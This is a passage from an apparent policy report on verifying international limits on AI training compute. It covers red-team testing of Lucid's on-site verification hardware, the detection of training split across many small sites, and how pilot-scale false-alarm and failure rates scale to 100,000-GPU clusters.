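4. A checking device inside the cluster compares all this with the host's signed manifest of its jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before it, so the host cannot quietly alter an old one.

Lucid also plans to develop versions of recomputation for its partners' clusters. Until then, most of the evidence comes from devices in or next to servers that the host controls.

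### Why the builder does not write the test

The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. If Lucid wrote the plan, it could leave out the attacks it feared most, perhaps without meaning to.

Even a plan written by someone else would lose much of its value if Lucid saw it early. Suppose the equipment has ten weak points, the plan tests five of them, and Lucid has time to repair five before the test. If Lucid has seen the plan, it can repair the five that will be tested and get a perfect score while the other five remain. If Lucid hasn't seen the plan and repairs five at random, the red team will find, on average, that two or three of the five it tests are still unrepaired. Readers will correctly conclude that about half the weak points remain.

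This independence may not extend to the pass marks. Lucid announced them and has not explained what part the institute played in choosing them. The institute is also both the host and the tester. Its staff know the building and control the servers, as a dishonest host's staff would, which makes the test more realistic. But they may also want the partnership to go well. An external evaluator, like those at the 2026 exercise in Namibia, could check how hard the red team tried. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that a certified third party run the servers of chip-tracking systems to avoid conflicts of interest.

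### Why failures have to come out

Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute agree on how they will publish the results, including the failures. Without such an agreement, readers could not tell whether a system passed because it was good or because it was lucky. If a system withstands a red team only one time in four, a company that commissions eight tests and publishes only the best result has a 90% chance of reporting a success.

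Outsiders also need to know whether the parties kept to the agreement. Lucid plans to release the publication protocol and the red team's methods when the project closes. The parties could publish a hash of the protocol and the test plan at the start. Anyone could then confirm at the end that nobody had changed them, and Lucid would learn nothing about the plan in the meantime.

A detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. To reduce this risk, the institute could announce at once that an attack succeeded, which claim it defeated and how long it took. It could then release the technical details after the repair. The protocol should set a deadline for releasing those details, or a slow repair could delay them indefinitely.

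Lucid Computing applies a milder rule at a separate site in Sunnyvale, California. Its *Lab Access Program* offers qualified researchers free use of the site if they commit to publishing their findings. They could test power and network monitoring there, although the site has no large training cluster.

### The four acceptance targets

Lucid lists four targets for the project:

- an error of at most 10% against H100 benchmarks when estimating computing from power use
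- detection of an unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detection of network traffic above approved thresholds
- repair of every flaw found in the test cycle with a severity rating of "high" or "critical".

Lucid does not specify whether the 10% error target for estimating computing from power refers to the average error or the largest, or whether it applies to each chip or to the whole cluster. One chip is about 6% of a sixteen-chip cluster, so an estimate for the whole cluster could be within 10% while one chip ran only undeclared work.

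An error figure becomes useful once someone turns it into a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. Suppose 95% of daily estimates fall within 10% of the truth, with the errors spread in a bell curve, and the verifier raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds the declared amount by more than 10%:

| Hidden work, as a share of declared work | Chance of an alarm each day |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
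| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 97.5% |

An honest host would face about nine false alarms a year. Averaging 30 daily estimates would cut a random error of 10% to about 2%, but it would not reduce an error that always went in the same direction.

A dishonest host would try to create that kind of error. A benchmark is a known workload that nobody designed to mislead, so a good score on it doesn't show how accurate the estimate would be if a host chose its workloads to distort the estimate. The red team should therefore choose some of the workloads on which Lucid measures the error.

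**Moving the chips.** This target doesn't specify a distance, deadline or detection probability, and all three affect how hard it is to meet. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains a common proposal in which servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 km away. The host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster.

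CSET rates this approach, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most feasible way to check location. Its accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it could catch moves to another country but cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also cannot show who is using a chip.

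The timing also proves nothing if a different device sends the reply. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret identifying key. They propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines regularly confirm that they are still next to each other. A smuggler would then have to move all the neighbouring machines too, which is easy when there are only two servers.

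The institute would need 29 moves without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 90% of moves. It would need another 29 for each distance it wanted to test separately, and each move would interrupt the servers' normal work. The result would interest companies as well as governments. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tool to prove where their chips are.

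A device that counts data should detect traffic far above a threshold almost every time, so this is probably the easiest target to meet. The meaning of a pass depends on the threshold and on the period over which the device averages traffic. A limit of one gigabit a second, averaged over an hour, would allow a host with a 400-gigabit-a-second link to send 450 gigabytes in nine seconds and then nothing for the rest of the hour.

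A patient host could stay within the limit and still steal a model. Using a tenth of a one-gigabit-per-second allowance, it could send out a one-terabyte model in 22 hours. Cankaya and colleagues would instead capture the traffic so that the verifier can check its contents later. Lucid's approach exposes less of the host's data, but it cannot distinguish a customer's files from a forbidden model of the same size. The test should also include legitimate surges in traffic, such as the arrival of a new model, to measure false alarms.

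**Repairing serious flaws.** This target covers security flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue, that score at least 7 out of 10 for severity. Meeting it would show that Lucid repairs what the red team finds, but only if the team finds serious flaws. A weak red team might find none, and Lucid would then meet the target without repairing anything.

The severity score is a poor guide to what matters in verification. It reflects the general harm a flaw could do to a computer system, so a flaw that lets the host slightly falsify its power readings might score below 7 and still defeat a claim. Some successful attacks, such as interfering with a sensor by hand, may never enter the catalogue.

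Two red teams could estimate how many flaws remain by working separately and then comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. The true number remaining is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

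### What the targets leave out

None of the four targets directly measures whether the equipment can identify which model is loaded. Attestation should catch an ordinary swap every time, because any change to the model changes its fingerprint. But if the host learns to forge the attestation report, the equipment would miss every swap. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that attestation requires trust in the chip's maker and usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Repeating a simple swap a hundred times would reveal little, so the red team should spend its time trying to forge the report.

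The targets also don't include a detection probability, a false-alarm rate or a limit on leakage. Lucid writes that routes by which secrets might leak will be "bounded and measured, not eliminated", but gives no bound. Lucid could set a bound and test it with a planted secret.

Even if the two servers ran for all 18 months without a false alarm, the project could show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about one per server per year. The institute should publish the individual readings as well as the totals, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with their power recordings, so that others can calculate error rates at other thresholds.

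Lucid does not call the system "treaty-grade". It acknowledges that it cannot check computers that lack its equipment, and that scaling from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand is an unsolved problem.

### What it means if the red team fails

Suppose the red team works for 1,000 hours and never gets a false claim past the equipment. If its chance of success is the same in every hour, this shows at 95% confidence that the average time to success is at least about 330 hours. A team of ten works 330 hours in less than a week, and a state that assigned 100 specialists for two years would put in about 360,000 hours. Assuming a constant chance of success can also overstate the equipment's security, because attackers often prepare for a long time before anything works, and a team that stops after 1,000 hours may have been close.

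The institute therefore has to report who the attackers were, how long they worked, what they could spend and what they knew. It can check their skill by having a third party hide flaws in the equipment. If the team finds only two of ten, there is little reason to trust the parts where it found nothing. The institute also has to list the attacks it prohibited. Because the servers are doing real work, it may forbid attacks that could damage them, but a real host would not be bound by that rule.

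Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as success for the red team. Lucid's design has overlapping layers, so the red team might falsify the power readings and still be caught because those readings don't match the network measurements. A sensible definition of success is that the equipment accepts a false claim for a stated period without raising an alarm. The report would list defeating a single layer as a partial success.

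Knowledge can make the largest difference. A host may have the design documents and a spare server on which to practise in private. An invented set of results, from three equally skilled teams, shows how much this could matter:

| What the red team had | Hours worked | Hours to first undetected success |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 2,000 | More than 2,000 |
| Design documents and source code | 1,400 | 1,400 |
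| The same, and a spare server | 350 | 350 |

A company that reported only the first row could truthfully advertise equipment that had withstood 2,000 hours of attack.

### Whether effort can replace probability

Some people would object that no such test can yield a detection probability, because the attacks that one red team tried are not a random sample of the attacks a state might use. Enough testing will reveal the failure rate of a machine that breaks down at random, but an adversary looks for the method that works and then uses it every time. The state can also read the published results and start where the team stopped. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop on verification, nacicankaya warns that it is easy to underestimate what great powers can do in cyberspace.

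This objection is right about new attacks. A 95% score against known attacks doesn't mean that a new attack has a 5% chance of working. But the institute can still measure how often the equipment catches each known attack, and the hours, money and equipment needed to find a new one. Testing laboratories already rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. If a repair raises the time to the first successful attack from 350 hours to 1,500 for equally skilled teams with the same information, the equipment has probably improved, though several teams would have to repeat the test to rule out luck.

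A red team's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If a team defeats the equipment in 350 hours, other attackers of similar skill can do it in about that time, and perhaps much less once they know the method. If a team fails, there may still be an easier attack that it never tried. The trial should also record results from before and after a repair separately. The result before the repair shows how the equipment handled an attack its builder had not prepared for, which is what a treaty partner most needs to know.

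High effort alone will not deter a state. At $150 an hour, 4,000 hours of expert work costs $600,000, a trivial sum beside the cost of training a leading model. The risk of being noticed matters more, so the red team should log every attempt, including those that set off an alarm. If the team needed 30 attempts on the live equipment and 12 raised alarms, a real host would probably have been exposed long before it succeeded. If the team practised on a spare server and then succeeded at the first live attempt, a real host would have run almost no risk.

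Measurements of effort also go out of date as AI models improve. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with such a model may need far fewer hours of human work. The institute should therefore record which AI models the red team used and how much computing power they used, and repeat the test when much stronger models appear.

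## Training spread over many sites

Lucid's test covers two servers at one institute, and Amodo's pilot covers a single rack. A host could divide a forbidden training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run had to exchange enormous amounts of data every few seconds. Newer methods need far less communication, and in 2026 researchers reported using one to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A high detection rate at one large site may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of detecting the same run split across 20 small sites.

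### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In *data parallelism*, a common way of dividing the work, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. Each group calculates a *gradient*, a list of how each weight should change, and the groups average their gradients before the next step. This keeps the copies identical, but every group has to wait for the slowest. *Agora* (2026) notes that one failed chip can stall the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours.

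A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. If a step takes ten seconds, each group has to send 160 gigabits a second. Links inside data centres can carry this much, but ordinary internet connections cannot. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model this way over a typical home upload speed would take about 5,000 years.

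If the groups exchange data only every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same 1,600 gigabits. The required speed falls to about 0.3 gigabits a second, which a good commercial internet connection can provide.

### Working alone, then merging

*Low-communication training* uses this saving. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, which works as follows:

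1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference to be merged.
4. The method averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared weights.
5. Every site loads the updated weights and starts again.

If *θ* is the set of shared weights at the start of a round and *θₘ* is the set at site *m* at the end, the average difference over *M* sites is

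Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*).

Subtracting Δ from *θ* would give the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, which improves the model.

Infrequent merging makes training less efficient. Models trained on different data at different sites drift apart, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Efficiency falls further as the number of sites grows. Using experiments from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one site for the same result.

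The original method still made every site wait at each merge. Google's version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets a central coordinator merge whatever has arrived while the other groups of chips keep training. In a simulation of 1.2 million unreliable chips, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips. Google designed the method for reliability, but it also matters for enforcement because closing one site would not stop the run.

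### The record from 2023 to 2026

Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training with eight workers and 500 times less communication. A replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), also trained across three countries. Its eight-worker test, on a model of 150 million parameters, caught up with the stronger of two ordinary baselines only at the end of training. Much larger runs followed:

| Run | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Sites or groups | Share of time spent computing |
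|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10²³ | Not reported here | Not reported here |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time | 94.5% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | About 8 × 10²¹ | 8 | 100% without failures |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama on several other tests. The two models' training data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate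 the effect of spreading training over many sites.

The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. With the compression settings Lidin and colleagues give, each update is about 2 GB and would take more than two minutes to send at their stated limit of 110 megabits a second, before any downloads. The true speeds may have been several times higher. A trial that relies on bandwidth to detect merges should therefore measure the traffic itself.

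The 94.5% figure also shows only how little time the chips spent waiting. Training across many sites can keep chips busy and still take more computation than training at a single site to produce an equally good model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that researchers still lack clear measurements of how overall efficiency changes with model size and distance between sites.

Training Covenant-72B took about half the computation at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run, and roughly a thousandth of what the largest models used in 2025. Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It doubted that these runs would catch up this decade, because their organisers could not gather enough chips.

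That forecast concerns networks of small companies and volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this decentralised training and distinguishes it from distributed training across several clusters. A state with its own chips would not have to recruit volunteers. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, leading companies already spread some runs, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, over multiple clusters. Those companies can afford much faster links between sites than a volunteer network can.

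### When each site looks harmless

A current sensor on a monitored chip should be able to detect low-communication training, because each site still runs the usual forward passes, backward passes and weight updates between merges. But some sites may have no sensor, and at monitored sites the hidden work may be too small to stand out.

An agreement might let each of a host's 20 frontier clusters leave 0.1% of its server-hours unexplained each month. The unexplained hours at one cluster would provide about a quarter of the computation needed for a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so all 20 clusters together would provide enough for five such runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore counts computation across locations and suggests stricter thresholds for the separate checks, so that small violations cannot add up to a large one.

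The verifier can also combine weak evidence from many sites. Suppose an instrument's scores average 0 at sites with no hidden training and 0.5 at sites with a little, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. If the verifier judges each of 20 sites separately, and sets the threshold so that an honest host has a 2.3% chance of any false alarm, it catches a host that is training at all 20 sites only about 10% of the time. If it averages the 20 scores, it catches the same host 59% of the time with the same false-alarm rate.

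This works only if the errors at different sites are independent, which they may not be if all 20 run the same unusual software. The verifier also has to know which sites belong together. A trial should therefore score the network of sites as well as each site, and an agreement should require hosts to declare which sites are under common ownership and control.

### The smallest site a verifier can find

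Pooling does not help with sites missing from the list. MIRI would require registration of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. Two of the other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. But outsiders can reliably find only facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, even when nobody is hiding them. Under any of these thresholds, a host would have to declare smaller sites that a verifier might never find.

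Scher and Thiergart consider splitting a training run that would normally need one site with 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so power use alone would not make such a site conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily afford a 30% increase in cost.

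The *smallest detectable site* depends on how long the verifier searches, what information it has and whether the host is hiding anything. A trial can measure it without building secret data centres. The organisers could recruit owners of existing AI sites of many sizes, then mix those sites with similar buildings that contain no AI chips. A search team would then try to identify the AI sites from satellite images, power records and trade data.

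The organisers would report the share of AI sites found at each size and the share of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged. If the team finds 90% of sites with 10,000 chips, 50% of those with 3,000 and 5% of those with 500, a treaty threshold of 16 chips would need some other means of enforcement. If the team searches 5,000 ordinary data centres and wrongly flags 2% of them, inspectors will have to visit 100 buildings that are not AI sites.

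Existing sites are easier to find than secret ones because their owners have usually announced them or sought permits. Trial results based on existing sites therefore give an optimistic estimate of how well a search team would find secret ones. To reduce this bias, some owners should remove public information about their sites from the material given to the team.

### Finding at least one of many

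Spreading training over more sites gives the verifier more chances to find one. If it has a chance *p* of finding each of *k* sites, and the searches succeed or fail independently, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of finding each site | 1 site | 5 sites | 20 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

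Whether dispersal helps a cheating host depends on how quickly *p* falls as sites get smaller. Suppose a verifier has a 60% chance of finding one large site. It is at least as likely to find one or more of 20 small sites if its chance of finding each is 4.5% or more. Below that, the small sites are safer for the host. The shape of the size curve therefore matters more than any single threshold.

The formula can be badly wrong if the sites share a feature that makes them hard to find. If there is a 50% chance that the host's type of building hides every site from the search, the chance of finding at least one cannot exceed 50%, however many sites there are.

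Once the verifier finds one site, shared suppliers, staff or network addresses may lead it to others. A trial should measure the chance of finding the first site separately from the number of additional sites the verifier finds by following these leads.

### Traffic between sites

The sites have to exchange updates, so network traffic could provide a lead before any site has been identified. During Covenant-72B's training, with 20 participants and the reported compression, each participant would have downloaded about 37 GB of the others' updates every 21 minutes.

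Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, doubts that monitoring the public internet would reveal such exchanges, because most traffic is encrypted and the exchanges can require no more traffic than ordinary users generate. He rates this countermeasure "very low" in effectiveness against both states and other actors, but also calls for more research.

A verifier with network taps at declared sites is better placed, because the host must explain the data that leaves. Scher and Thiergart also suggest capping the bandwidth out of each group of chips at a level that allows text replies but not training gradients. Low-communication methods make the cap harder to set. Cankaya allowed just under one gigabit a second for the replies of 256 GPUs, which is about three times the traffic in the 100-billion-parameter example. A cap at that level would not prevent the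 merges, so it would have to be much tighter or be combined with checks on the content of the data.

A trial should report the share of merges that the verifier recognises and how many innocent transfers it flags, such as backups, software updates and copies of permitted models. It should report results for taps and for outside monitoring separately, because success with taps does not show that the verifier can detect training at undeclared sites.

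### Whether limits on size can still work

Some researchers conclude that limits based on the size of a training run or cluster will become impossible to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and so cannot be governed without controlling all distributed computing. The paper also warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

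Rahman's simulation suggests that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training computation while keeping each site below every proposed registration threshold. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run just above MIRI's limit and $3.8 billion for one at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, training over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training at one site.

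These costs may understate the difficulty of matching a frontier model. The memory at each small site limits the size of the model, and training a small model for too long wastes computation. In the simulation, the most expensive run produced a model only as good as one that a single site could train with about a fifth of the computation. The estimates are also uncertain at this scale, because Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number.

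*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, argues that spreading the work leaves several other checks in place. Inspectors may miss small clusters, but a record of who has held each chip since manufacture would still show that chips were missing. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could also reveal the operation, because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

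Rahman agrees that dispersal creates new weaknesses, because a less efficient operation needs more chips and more sites need more staff. He nevertheless rates two of the four main countermeasures lower against states than against other actors:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
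| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

These are judgements, not measured detection rates. Rahman estimates that the memory rule would require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half.

Chip tracking has already worked poorly between Malaysia and China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including its server, that would be about 75,000 GPUs, enough for 15 sites of 5,000 each. Trade records can therefore expose a large diversion, though perhaps too late to stop a training run.

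Whistleblowing is harder to assess in a trial because volunteers who report a staged violation risk nothing, whereas real employees might face prison. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people needed to develop models, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

Inspecting large data centres cannot by itself enforce a limit on training, as sceptics rightly argue. But a host that spreads training over many sites still needs the chips, so the number of sites matters much less if the parties can account for nearly all the chips. Neither a lower registration threshold nor a perfect sensor at declared sites will solve the problem if a state already has a large untracked stock.

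### A trial across several sites

A multi-site trial could begin with eight volunteer sites, each with eight GPUs doing permitted work. The organisers would stage violations that all involve the same total amount of training, but vary how many sites share it. In other runs, the sites would exchange large files for permitted reasons. The inspectors would not know which sites were working together, and a red team would design the violations within agreed safety and security rules.

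Suppose the organisers seed 40 violations at each level of dispersal and get these invented results:

| Sites sharing the training | Share of those sites flagged | Violations with at least one site flagged | Expected if sites were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 75% | 91% |
| 8 | 20% | 55% | 83% |

The last two columns test the independence assumption. If it held, the verifier would have caught about 33 of the 40 violations with eight sites, but it caught only 22. The misses came in clusters, probably because some disguises worked at every site. Using the formula to predict the result for 100 sites would be a mistake. A single-site trial would have produced a figure of 90% and not revealed the problem.

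The 120 seeded runs and 200 honest ones, each lasting a day on 64 GPUs, would take about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Many runs would use the same eight sites, so the organisers should repeat part of the trial at new sites to check that the results do not depend on the original buildings or staff.

The inspectors should also have to identify which sites were working together and estimate their combined computation. If they flag one site but treat it as an isolated small breach, they could miss the main violation. The organisers should therefore score separately whether the inspectors found any site, linked the correct sites, and showed that the sites' total exceeded the limit.

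The time-to-result measure needs a similar change. A run that tolerates lost sites can continue after inspectors close the first one, and the closure may warn the host. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. If an operation uses 20 equal sites and could still finish in time with 12, inspectors have to stop at least nine. If they find the first site in three days and the ninth in 40, the trial should report 40 days as the time needed to stop the violation.

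## Scaling a pilot's results to a frontier cluster

Verification pilots are affordable because they are small. Lucid's testbed has sixteen chips and Amodo's pilot has a single rack, while a frontier cluster has about 100,000 chips, roughly 6,000 times as many as Lucid's testbed. Most of the quantities a trial measures do not scale in proportion to the number of chips.

### How each quantity grows

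| What the quantity depends on | Examples | Change from 16 chips to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips or links | Sensors, false alarms, breakdowns | About 6,000 times as many |
| Share of the work that is false | Reruns needed to catch a false record | None if the share stays the same |
| Weakest point | Tampering, badly fitted devices | At least one gap becomes very likely |
| Conditions missing from the pilot | Several customers, daily repairs, traffic between halls | Unknown |

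Recomputation results should transfer well if the pilot uses a realistic share of false work. A training run at MIRI's proposed limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of a month's work at a 100,000-chip cluster. Sixteen chips supply only 11,520 chip-hours in a month, so organisers cannot seed a violation that large. They can seed one of about 45 chip-hours, which is the same share of the pilot's work and takes the same number of reruns to detect. But a violation this small leaves much less of other kinds of evidence, such as large files to save and move, so the pilot could understate how well checks for that evidence would work at a frontier cluster.

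Monitoring gaps increase with the number of devices. Suppose installers mistakenly leave one link in 10,000 unmonitored. A pilot with 32 links would have a 0.3% chance of containing a gap, while a site with 100,000 links would have about ten gaps. The damage depends on where the gaps are. A missing current sensor hides one chip, but an unmonitored link to the outside could let the host send out a whole model. According to Lucid Computing, the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices in the data path and ensuring that they are properly installed.

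Averaging over many chips reduces measurement errors only if they are random. Kimpson and colleagues found that A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3% in the energy they used per operation. If each chip's error were an independent 2%, the average over 100,000 chips would be accurate to better than 0.01%. But if the verifier's reference chip were itself 2% off, the estimate for the whole cluster would be off by the output of 2,000 chips, enough to complete a run at MIRI's limit in six days. The researchers leave open how to extend their upper bound on hidden work from one chip to a facility, partly because the host chooses how to divide its declared work among the chips.

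Some signals become clearer in a larger cluster. On a single A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because one chip never pauses to exchange results with others. In a large run, Kimpson and colleagues expect this signal to grow in proportion to the number of chips, *N*, while the unsynchronised fluctuations from each chip's own power controller grow only as √*N*. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the signal-to-noise ratio would therefore be about 300 times higher than on one chip if all the chips trained together, but only about 3 times higher if 1,000 of them did. A one-chip pilot could make a building's power meter look useless even though it would work well against a large violation.

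The last row of the table is the hardest to plan for. A frontier site may rent chips to customers who are allowed to fine-tune existing models, which means adjusting them with a little extra training. A power meter would also detect these permitted jobs, so the verifier would need other evidence to tell which job caused a signal and how large that job was.

The verifier may need a different method for internal traffic in a large cluster. A pilot on one rack might be able to record everything, but Cankaya judges that storing all the traffic inside a large data centre is infeasible. The host might have to regenerate the data later, and even a tiny rounding difference would change the hash. The taps could keep samples of the raw data to avoid this problem, but that would put the host's secrets inside the verifier's equipment. A leakage score from a pilot that stored only hashes would then no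 longer apply.

The boundary of the site also changes with scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Meta so large that it spans several buildings. Messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Taps around one building would therefore record a lot of ordinary work crossing the boundary.

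### One alarm every 8.8 hours

Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a cluster would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

If an inspector needed an hour to clear each one, 11,400 inspectors would have to be on duty day and night.

With only one alarm as evidence, the 95% interval for the cluster runs from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour. The rate for a busy cluster is even more uncertain, because the chip spent only half an hour generating text, which is too short to rule out 630,000 an hour.

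Suppose the parties would tolerate one false alarm a month from the whole cluster. That is one in 73 million chip-hours, about 8 million times less often than in the experiment. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, organisers need about three times that many chip-hours without a false alarm:

3 × 100,000 × 730 ≈ 220 million.

| Chips in the trial | Time needed without a false alarm |
|---|---|
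| 16 | 1,560 years |
| 1,000 | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 3 months |

The false-alarm rate on a frontier cluster can be measured in a reasonable time only on the cluster itself. The parties could treat the cluster's first three months of monitoring as part of the trial, and agree not to treat an alarm in that period as an accusation. A pilot can still measure the share of false alarms that gets past each filter in the system. Multiplying these shares gives a forecast for the cluster, but only if the filters make their mistakes independently.

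### How often honest hardware fails

The verifier also has to deal with real faults that have innocent causes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on GPU communication software, cites an estimate that if the link between each GPU and its network switch lasted five years on average, a training job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer its first link failure within half an hour.

Records from real clusters point to similar rates. Hardware caused 78% of the 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a more recent Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. At the small end, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. Scaling each record in proportion to the number of GPUs gives:

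| Record | GPUs | Forecast for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | One failure every 23 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | One every 30 minutes |
| Meta's more recent run | About 32,000 | One every 50 minutes, at eight GPUs per server |

For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. It is nearly three times the rate implied by scaling up their own 32,000-GPU run in proportion to size. Different equipment or a broader definition of failure could explain the difference, or a larger network may create failures that a smaller one does not. Either way, proportional scaling could be wrong by a factor of three even when the same company runs both clusters.

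These counts come from training, where one failed chip can stop thousands of others. A cluster that ran only inference would have fewer large interruptions, but its chips would still fail. Most of these failures would look nothing like hidden training, but they would still disturb the verifier's records, because chips go idle without warning, work moves to spare machines and software restarts.

Hardware that gives wrong results is harder to handle than hardware that breaks down. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip returns an incorrect result without reporting an error, so an honest host could fail a rerun. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it and cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In the 32,000-GPU run, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent corruption, to seven servers, and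 some of the investigations took several days.

With only seven bad servers among about 4,000, a pilot on two randomly chosen servers has a 0.35% chance of including a bad one. The verifier would almost certainly see no errors in the pilot, conclude that honest chips never give wrong answers, and then treat the first wrong answer at the full cluster as strong evidence of cheating.

Many faults leave nothing for an inspector to examine. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster, both cited in *Leto* (2026). A host that blamed a temporary fault for a gap in its records could therefore be telling the truth and have no broken part to show. Fault rates also change with the hardware. *Leto* cites evidence that the H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older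 A100, so a budget for innocent faults measured on one generation of chips may not suit the next.

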